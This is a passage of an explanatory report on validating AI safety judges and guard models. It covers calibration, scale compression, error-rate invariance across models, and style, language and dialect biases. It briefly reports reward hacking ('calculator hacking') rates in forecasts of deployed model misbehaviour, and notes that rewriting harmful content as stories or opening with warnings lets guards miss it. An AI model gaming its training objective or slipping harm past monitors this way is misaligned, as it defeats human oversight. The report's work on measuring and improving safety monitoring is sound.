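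Scores on difficult tests can even move in the opposite direction from performance in live traffic. Early live measurements showed, with low statistical confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant handled mental-health conversations slightly better than its predecessor, but it did slightly worse on the difficult set. OpenAI notes that the two methods measure different things. The difficult conversations are typically very long and include bad responses from earlier models, so both results could be right.

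*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative tested at OpenAI. The researchers took a random sample of real conversations with an existing model, removed the last response, and had the new model write another. An automated grader then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. For the kinds that the difficult prompts also covered and whose rates later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were hardly better than guessing, at 54%.

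The predicted rates were rougher, usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the training objective). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Averaged over all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the later measurements, so both could include the same false alarms even when they match closely.

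Before testing GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or higher. By the rule of three, even a perfect detector would need about 100,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one example of behaviour that occurs at that rate.

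## Do classifier scores rise in step with human ratings?

The corrections described so far treat every verdict as a yes or a no. Many judges give a score instead, and developers either average the scores or count the items that reach a cut-off, as Bloom does with transcripts that score 7 or more. Both the average and the count can be wrong even if the judge ranks every item correctly.

### How a linearity study works

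A linearity study checks whether an instrument's bias stays the same across its range. For a judge, the steps are:

1. Choose items whose human ratings cover the whole scale, including both ends.
2. Have the judge score each item several times and take the average, since a single score mixes bias with random scatter.
3. Subtract the human rating from the average score to get the bias for that item.
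4. Plot the bias against the human rating and fit a straight line.

If the line is flat, the judge has linearity. The line's height is the offset, which an analyst can remove by subtracting a constant. If the line slopes downwards, the judge scores mild items too high and severe items too low, which is called scale compression. Many studies instead plot the judge's score against the human rating, where linearity gives a slope of 1 and scale compression gives a slope below 1.

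In this made-up example, both judges rank five responses exactly as the humans do, so both have a rank correlation of 1.0.

| Scorer | Scores for five responses | Mean | Slope | Share scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | – | 40% |
| Judge A | 2, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 1 | 60% |
| Judge B | 3, 4, 5.5, 6, 6.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% |

Subtracting 1 from each of Judge A's scores corrects them all. Judge B has the right mean, but its bias runs from +2 on the mildest response to −1.5 on the most severe, and none of its scores reach the cut-off. Adding 1 to its scores would correct the share of responses that reach the cut-off but make the mean 1 too high. Judge B's scores are linear in the everyday sense, since they lie on a straight line (2.5 plus half the human rating), but they lack linearity as engineers define it because the bias changes with severity.

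Human ratings contain sizeable random errors, so they need a precaution that brass weights don't. Suppose essays average 500 points out of 1,000, and 70% of the variance in one rater's scores reflects real differences in quality. Random error raised some of the scores this rater set at 800, so the true average of those essays is about 500 + 0.7 × 300 = 710. A perfect judge would give them 710 on average and appear 90 points too harsh. The same judge would appear 90 points too generous on essays the rater scored at 200. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it looks exactly like compression, in which a classifier's scores are too low for good essays and too high for bad ones.

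Averaging several raters reduces the problem. An analyst can also group the items by one rater's scores and measure the bias against another's. Medical researchers often use a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two methods' scores against their average. The slope is zero when both sets of scores have the same spread, so a clear slope suggests that one set is compressed relative to the other.

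### Essay grading

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, with hypotheses and decision rules pre-registered. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Correlations with the human scores did not reflect these differences, as all 12 were between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but its scores averaged 147 points below the human reference.

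The bias also changed with essay quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. The average offset across all judges was −88 points, so adding 88 to every score would leave the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 points too low.

Those two figures are less reliable than the rest of the audit. The analysis by quality was exploratory rather than pre-registered, and each Brazilian essay had only one human score, so regression to the mean must account for some of the pattern. Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays in which two trained raters had graded every essay, grouping the essays by the first rater's score and measuring the judges' bias relative to the second rater's. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the two human raters in the same way.

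On two of the four sets, all 11 judges still available showed compression, with median slopes of −0.72 points on a 5-point range and −3.28 points on a 12-point range. The human control had a positive slope. The third set showed no compression, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Brazilian figures as upper bounds. Compression occurs on some tasks, but nobody can assume it will occur on a new one or predict its direction.

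With a pass mark of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though the human reference had passed them. Correcting its offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced these wrongful fails to 10% of the set but produced wrongful passes for another 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

### Workplace tasks

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, examined the same kind of cut-off. Workers had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations from 1 to 9, where 7 means just good enough to use without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared 4,501 of these ratings with scores from 33 judge configurations, which combined different models, prompts and training. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share that the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, depending on the configuration.

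All 33 configurations ordered pairs of responses better than chance, but how well a configuration ordered pairs was a poor guide to how high its scores were. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge agreed with the workers on 59.5% and 59.6% of pairs, respectively, yet their average scores were 4.4 points apart on the nine-point scale.

GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average bias, at 0.12 points above the workers' mean, but it still accepted too many responses (78.4%). Its scores were less spread out than the workers' and clustered near the cut-off, so a small shift moves many responses across it.

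This matters when a developer chooses between judges. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. Choosing the judge that ordered pairs best gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the acceptance share. Choosing the judge with the smallest average bias always selected GPT-OSS-120B and gave an error of 17.3 points. Choosing the judge whose acceptance share was closest to the workers' gave the lowest error, 5.8 points.

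These errors come from grading essays and judging workplace documents, which are not safety tasks. The arithmetic of offsets and cut-offs is the same for harm scores, but the errors may differ in size.

### Studies closer to safety

The nearest equivalent for harm is *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models' stories. It compared harmfulness ratings from 23 models with average human ratings for 1,580 stereotyped associations, and fitted a line for each model. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated almost every category as less harmful than people did, by up to about one point, while several OpenAI models were close to the human ratings or slightly above them. These differences were mainly in overall harshness, which is the easier kind of error to correct.

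Many safety validations can't show whether classifier scores rise in step with human ratings. The judge in *MHSafeEval* scores harm in counselling conversations from 1 to 5, but the two experts who checked it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which the researchers compared with whether the judge scored 2 or more. The researchers conclude that the severity scale captures clinically meaningful distinctions. The test supports this only for the step between 1 and 2, because agreement would have been the same if the judge had assigned scores of 3, 4 and 5 at random.

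Combining judges can also compress scores. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle mental-health crises, a panel of models did no better than the best single judge at rating responses on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that averaging pulled the ratings towards the middle. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, for example, and the average can be 1 or 5 only if every judge gives that rating.

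### Placing models on a human hate-speech scale

Slopes and offsets treat every step on a rating scale as the same size, so going from 2 to 3 counts the same as going from 6 to 7. People may not use the numbers that way. Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, estimates the step sizes from the data and separates the rater's strictness from the item's properties.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to a collection of social-media comments that 11,143 people had rated by answering ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. For two neighbouring answers to a question, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

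log(*P*(more hateful answer) / *P*(less hateful answer)) = θ − δ − α − τ.

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to get a high answer on that question, α is the rater's severity, and τ is the threshold between the two answers. Suppose θ is 2, δ is 1 and τ is 0. For a rater with severity 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5, so the odds of choosing the more hateful answer are about 1.6 to 1. For a rater with severity −0.5, the odds are about 4.5 to 1.

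The minus sign before α makes the word "severity" easy to misread. The term comes from exam marking, where a severe rater gives low marks. A severe rater of hate speech also gives low marks, and so labels fewer comments as hateful.

Sachdeva and Boudol placed language models on the human scale by fixing each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from people. They then estimated the models' severities from 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. All nine models in the main comparison had lower severity than the median human rater, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Across a larger group of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to flag less readily (correlation of 0.52).

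The models' severity varied with the question, so a single severity per model did not describe them fully. All nine were more likely to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech than their overall severity would predict. They were generally less likely than predicted to give high answers to questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, apparently because they interpreted those questions more literally than people did. A correction based on the direct question would therefore be wrong for the most extreme questions.

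Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' answers alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but it spread the most severe questions further apart. On those questions, the thresholds between answers were out of order, with "strongly agree" sometimes easier to reach than "agree". This means at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice for any comment, so a five-point question effectively has fewer than five levels. People had similar trouble with these questions, and the creators of the human scale had already merged the answers into two. The models still agreed with one another fairly well on the violence question, so measuring their agreement would not have revealed the disordered thresholds.

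The comments came from people, mostly in English, so these severities don't show how strict the same models would be on a chatbot's answers.

### Repairing the scores

An analyst with a set of human ratings can convert a judge's scores to the human scale without retraining the judge. The simplest corrections subtract an offset or fit a straight line, and more flexible ones can fit a curve.

Isotonic regression replaces each judge score with the average human rating of the items that received it. If the average falls as the judge's score rises, the method merges neighbouring scores until the averages never decrease. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used it to calibrate a panel of three models against medical specialists, who had scored 330 diagnoses for accuracy and patient safety. They report both raw and corrected results,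 so readers can see how much the correction matters.

Quantile matching instead lines up the distribution of judge scores with the distribution of human ratings. If 60% of the judge's scores are 5 or lower and 60% of the human ratings are 4 or lower, a judge score of 5 becomes a 4. A third option is to calibrate the probability of crossing the cut-off directly by recording, for each judge score, the share of items that people rated 7 or more.

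These repairs can produce very different results. Suppose people have rated 100 responses, and the judge scored each response 5 or 6.

| Judge's score | Responses | Humans gave 4 | Humans gave 8 | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 6.5 |

People rated 40% of these responses 7 or higher. The last column of the next table shows the result of applying each repair to a new batch, in which the judge gives 20 responses a 5 and 80 a 6. If the share of responses that people rate 7 or higher at each judge score stays the same, they would rate 55% of the new batch 7 or higher.

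| Method | A score of 5 becomes | A score of 6 becomes | Share at 7 or more, labelled set | Share at 7 or more, new batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Isotonic regression | 5.0 | 6.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Quantile matching | 4 | 8 | 40% | 80% |
| Calibrating the probability directly | 25% | 62.5% | 40% | 55% |
| Same probability for every response | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Isotonic regression gets the average right, but averages are less spread out than individual ratings, and neither average reaches 7 here. Lyu and Thompson found the same problem in real data. Isotonic regression reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 points for every judge with nearly complete scores, but applying the cut-off to the corrected scores left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the acceptance share. Calibrating the probability directly reduced the error to at most 0.1 percentage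 points.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every response the same probability, without using the judge's scores, did about equally well. A constant can match the overall share without telling any responses apart, as in the earlier example of a classifier that always answers 0.37. A fairer test would compare shares for separate groups of items, or for new batches in which the true share has changed. Even direct calibration assumes that a given score keeps its meaning, much as PPI++ relies on a stable precision.

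Correcting a judge's scores can't add information that the scores lack. After isotonic regression, the best judge in Lyu and Thompson's data explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, partly because each response was rated by only one worker, whose random error no judge can predict. A correction that never reverses the order of two scores also can't improve a ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared more than a dozen corrections on five sets of ratings, and the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction.

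In the same comparison, quantile matching did best overall and reduced the typical error by 31%. Sunkavalli found the opposite on the Brazilian essays, using 100 of them to fit each correction.

| Repair | Typical error on other essays, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset | 160 |
| Straight line | 154 |
| Quantile matching | 178 |

Theory predicts nearly the same errors for quantile matching even with unlimited essays, although Sunkavalli attributes its poor result to overfitting, meaning that it fitted chance features of the 100 essays. If the judge's scores have a correlation *r* with human scores whose standard deviation is *s*, the typical (root-mean-square) error is *s*√(1 − *r*²) for the best straight line and *s*√(2(1 − *r*)) for scores with the same spread as the human scores. With the audit's average *r* of about 0.515 and an *s* of about 180 points, these come to 154 and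 177 points. Quantile matching produces a realistic spread but larger errors on individual essays, so it is a poor choice for grading one student but may be a good one for describing a whole year group.

In two studies, adding human labels reduced error only slightly. In Sunkavalli's audit, the error after an offset correction fell only from 167 to 160 points as the number of human-scored essays rose from 10 to 100. Subasic and colleagues found that using all available ratings instead of a tenth reduced the error by 4.3%. The task mattered more than the number of labels. None of their methods worked well on a benchmark where the scoring rules change from item to item, presumably because the same score means different things on different items.

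### Do stated probabilities match frequencies?

Guard models usually produce a probability that a text is unsafe, so "calibrated" here has its machine-learning sense, meaning that a guard's confidence matches how often it is correct. Researchers check this with a reliability diagram, which resembles a linearity plot. They sort verdicts into bins by the guard's confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and plot the share of correct verdicts in each bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the guard is calibrated and below it if the guard is overconfident.

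The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 97%, of which 90% are correct, and 20 with an average confidence of 75%, of which 65% are correct. Its ECE is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6 points.

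*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for classifying users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge).

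ECE does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, and one of the paper's striking results probably reflects underconfidence. On prompts that contained jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so if both figures describe the same verdicts, most of the 34.9% must come from underconfidence.

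Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the guards' miscalibration. Temperature scaling divides a guard's log-odds by a constant chosen on labelled data. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 98.2% (log-odds of 4) becomes 88.1% (log-odds of 2), while every verdict stays the same. Fitting the constant on one benchmark and applying it to the others improved most guards' calibration on responses but raised MD-Judge's average ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration gives the guard an empty input, measures its bias towards one label, and corrects for it. This improved most guards' calibration on prompts but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

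Newer guards are somewhat better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured 13 guards on seven benchmarks and found average ECEs from 8.75% to 25.77%. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest ECE. It compares how well a text fits each label instead of predicting the label directly. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but its ECE was 13.84%.

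A single average can also hide the most dangerous errors, which are those a guard makes with near-certainty. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had nearly equal ECEs in these tests (12.74% and 12.63%), but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. It is 2.3 when that probability is 10% and 6.9 when it is 0.1%, so a high figure suggests that the guard was nearly certain of some wrong answers. Human reviewers would never see those mistakes if the system sent them only uncertain verdicts.

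Extreme confidence also makes it hard to move the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons in writing first. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless texts, this guard kept about a tenth of its sensitivity, because it gave almost no intermediate scores at which to set a stricter threshold.

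A model can rank cases well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities on new data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was correct and tested them on 13 unseen datasets. These models ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones well, but the best of them still had an ECE of about 21%. *UniGuard* (2026) tries to calibrate the guard during training by comparing its confidence on one version of a case with the probability it gives to the correct label when the case appears in other formats.

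Like precision, a guard's calibration depends on prevalence. Suppose a guard's score of 90% is accurate on a benchmark where half of the texts are unsafe, so a text with that score has odds of 9 to 1 of being unsafe. If only 1% of live messages are unsafe and the guard scores safe and unsafe messages as it did on the benchmark, the prior odds fall from even to 1 to 99. The same score then corresponds to odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

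## Do a classifier's errors stay the same across models, styles, people and versions?

A team comparing ten models can measure its judge's errors once and reuse the results in the Rogan–Gladen correction for all ten only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, a condition called invariance. When sensitivity or specificity differs between models, corrected rates can be further from the truth than raw ones and can put the models in the wrong order.

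### Borrowing another model's error rates

Suppose people have labelled responses from model B but none from model A, so an analyst corrects A's flag rate with the judge's error rates on B. If *x* is A's true rate and *Sp* is specificity, the judge's average flag rate on A is

*f* = *J*(A) × *x* + (1 − *Sp*(A)).

The correction subtracts the false-alarm rate for B and divides by J for B:

estimate = (*f* − (1 − *Sp*(B))) / *J*(B).

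Putting the first equation into the second gives

estimate = (*J*(A) / *J*(B)) × *x* + (*Sp*(B) − *Sp*(A)) / *J*(B).

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the estimate equals *x*. Otherwise the first term scales the true rate up or down, and the second adds a constant error. The constant matters most for rare behaviour. With a *J*(B) of 0.8, a one-percentage-point difference in specificity moves the estimate by 1.25 points, which is more than the true rate if only 1% of responses are unsafe.

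In this made-up example, the judge misses more of model A's unsafe responses but raises fewer false alarms on its safe ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 10% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 3.1% | 6.0% |

Model A is less safe than Model B, but its corrected rate is about half of B's. The raw flag rates also put the models in the wrong order. A shared correction always keeps that order, and here it widens the gap from 2.3 points to 2.9.

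PPI++ has the same problem if its labels also come only from model B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that, even under invariance, PPI++ is then unbiased only if its weight λ is 1/*J*, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler tested shared corrections on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. The benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy. "Positive" here means a correct answer.

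These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge. The corrected figures are medians over repeated resampling, so the differences don't always match the columns exactly.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw share accepted by the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
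| Each corrected with its own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with labels from each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, mainly because it accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With these error rates, the formula above gives an estimate of about 31% for Gemma, whose true accuracy was 76.6%. The actual estimate was lower, at 24.4%, because the judge happened to accept fewer of Gemma's answers on the test questions than expected from its measured error rates.

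Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ gave the correct direction for the difference, but its estimate was three times the true value. Doubling the number of labels narrowed its interval to a range of 9.0 to 19.5 points, which still excludes the true value.

A J of 0.09 is unusually poor. The formula divides by J, so a better judge would distort the result less. In Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. When the two values were furthest apart, the shared correction was more biased than the raw rates, and its intervals contained the true value less often.

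Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. The models shouldn't share a correction if that interval excludes zero, but an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing one. On mathematics questions, for example, the interval was −0.25 to 0.02, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost tied.

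The difference in J can also hide differences in sensitivity and specificity that cancel out. On engineering questions, Mistral Large had a specificity of 63.7% for Gemma and 79.6% for Qwen, a clear difference. Its sensitivity differed in the opposite direction (70.5% against 65.0%), so the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead, when the true lead was 1.2 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have given a warning. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both, each with a confidence interval.

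These checks need labelled responses from every model, so the team still has to do some of the labelling that a shared correction was meant to avoid. It will save work later if the error rates prove stable and it keeps using the same judge on the same models.

### Finding biases with a regression

Sensitivity and specificity describe yes-or-no verdicts. For judges that give scores, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, proposed fitting one statistical model to the human and automated scores together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, start with

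φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model,

where "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, and "model" is +1 for responses from model A and −1 for those from model B. The log-odds of a score above *j* are φ − *c*, where *c* is a cut-point for that score. As in Rasch measurement, the steps between scores need not be equal.

The grader effect is 2β₁, the difference between the judge and the human. If β₁ is −0.5, the judge's log-odds of giving a high score are 1 lower than the human's. If the human would score half of the responses 7 or higher, the judge would score about 27% that high.

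A grader effect alone rarely changes which model comes out ahead, because it shifts φ equally for both. An interaction, in which a grader is harsher or more lenient towards one model's responses, is a greater danger. Dubois and colleagues add a term for each pairing of grader and model to look for self-preference, the tendency of a grader to favour responses from its own model family. The made-up averages below illustrate an interaction.

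| Grader | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| Judge from A's family | 7.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 |
| Judge from B's family | 5.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |

Compared with the human, each judge favours its own family by one point. Without the human scores, an analyst would see that the judges disagree but couldn't tell whether one or both were biased.

Judges don't always favour models from their own family. One of Fiedler's judges, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as Gemma 3. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually ahead of Qwen, but this judge put it 11.5 points behind, almost as far as Mistral Large did.

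The regression can also include response length. When graders choose the better of two responses, Dubois and colleagues add the difference in length, with a separate coefficient for each grader. If a judge's coefficient is 0.3 per 100 tokens (word fragments), it will choose a response that is 200 tokens longer about 65% of the time when it would otherwise choose each response half the time. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so it is useful to compare the judge's coefficient with the human's.

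The regression can also separate bias from noise, which an ordinary agreement measure combines. Suppose a human scores four responses 5, 6, 7 and 8. One judge gives 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another gives 7, 5, 8 and 6. Neither judge matches the human on any response. Adding 2 to each of the first judge's scores makes all four match, but no constant does that for the second judge.

Dubois and colleagues do the equivalent with Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of graders. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They remove each grader's estimated effect, simulate new scores from the regression, and recalculate alpha. In their example, alpha began below zero and rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. If alpha had stayed low, adjusting each grader's overall strictness would not have helped.

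All of their examples use simulated data. The version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adds ways to correct the biases but demonstrates these methods on simulated examples too. Simulations can show that the regression recovers biases the researchers put in, but not how large such biases are in real safety judges or whether the regression includes the right features. For instance, the regression won't show that writing style matters unless the analyst adds a term for it.

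### Writing style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested for style effects directly in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model rewrite 100 model responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People relabelled the rewrites and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed which responses counted as harmful. Four judges then labelled each version, and stories had the largest effect on their labels.

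| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: story | False alarms: original | False alarms: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

With 50 harmful responses, each miss raises the miss rate by two percentage points. The 12 extra misses by HarmBench's classifier are hard to explain by chance, but WildGuard's five extra misses could be chance. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

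Such a shift would badly distort a corrected rate. HarmBench's classifier flagged 39% of the stories. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the original responses gives 26%, but the true rate of harmful stories was 50%. A comparison between a model that tends to write in a literary style and one that writes in lists could be distorted in the same way.

Chatbot responses often include apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language-model judges which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't answer. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time.

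The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, which compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with five of the judges. The win rate fell by 8 points with another judge, Command R, and barely changed with two others. Real models apologise in only some of their responses, so the effect on an actual comparison would probably be even smaller, though it could still change the result of a close one.

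Response length had little effect on win rates. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reworded responses to make them longer without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. They suggest that earlier studies found a stronger bias towards long answers because the added text also changed their quality. The order of the responses had a larger effect than any wording. Claude 3 Haiku's bias towards whichever response came second shifted win rates by up to 29 points, although an analyst can cancel this by running every comparison in both orders.

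Some judges that agreed more with people were no less sensitive to these features. If 80% of the safe responses in a reference set contain an apology, a judge can score well on that set by detecting apologies. Its accuracy would fall on a newer model that declines without apologising, or one that apologises and answers anyway. A reference set can expose this problem if it includes enough unsafe responses with apologies and safe ones without them.

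### Harm category and language

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares six judges on GPT-4o Mini's responses to two groups of requests. The first group asked for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions about people, such as credit scores. The second concerned violence, self-harm and crime. On whether the English responses were safe, the judges' alpha was 0.60 for the second group but −0.04 for the first, even though pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 74% of responses in the first group.

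Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for much of the disagreement on advice. It labelled most of those responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges labelled fewer of them unsafe. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change the unsafe rate for financial advice a lot and the rate for violence very little. Part of this difference may come from the responses rather than the topics, because GPT-4o Mini mostly refused the violent requests, and refusals are easy to recognise.

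The researchers also translated the responses into five languages to test whether each judge's verdicts changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, which the English version also lacked. GPT-4o Mini gave every advice response the same safety verdict in every language, but a judge that gave every response the same verdict would be equally consistent. The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency but not accuracy.

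Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union had annotators check a judge's verdicts on responses from two models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The annotators and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed on between 6.7% and 8.9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and on at most 5% in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili.

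A shortage of training text doesn't explain this ranking, since Japanese has far more of it than Kiswahili. Some of the differences may come from the annotators. Each institute labelled its own languages, usually with few people and little cross-checking, so a strict team would disagree more often with the same judge. The tests also varied. The Cantonese set left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreements in every other language except English.

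These disagreement rates combine misses and false alarms, so they can't be used to correct a measured rate. The reasons annotators gave point mostly to misses. In the most common case, a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge often accepted it. The judge also failed to account for local circumstances, which can change the right label. For example, Canada's institute found that a Cantonese prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violations, because the poem's copyright had expired under Canadian law.

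Agreement was more encouraging in *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs with an average kappa of 0.63 across languages, within the range of the mostly English validations described earlier. The annotators' guidelines closely followed GPT-4o's prompt, which probably raised the agreement.

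Checking every language properly takes many labels. If a judge's sensitivity is 90% in one language and 80% in another, a developer needs about 200 positives in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten languages would need 2,000 positives, plus enough harmless items to compare specificity.

### Dialect and identity

Well before language-model judges were common, researchers found large differences in how classifiers labelled the speech of different groups. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. In every case, the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

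A higher flag rate doesn't prove that a classifier is biased, since the two groups of tweets could differ in content. But other studies traced part of the problem to the human labels. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. A later study by Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier that learned these patterns would look accurate against labels from the same annotators.

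The problem extends beyond dialect. The same overview describes a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated the Twitter accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) took statements that people had already rated for toxicity and rewrote them in several dialects, to separate the effect of dialect from that of content. It then measured whether language-model judges agreed with people and whether their verdicts stayed the same across dialects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* cites it as evidence that judges are inconsistent between dialects.

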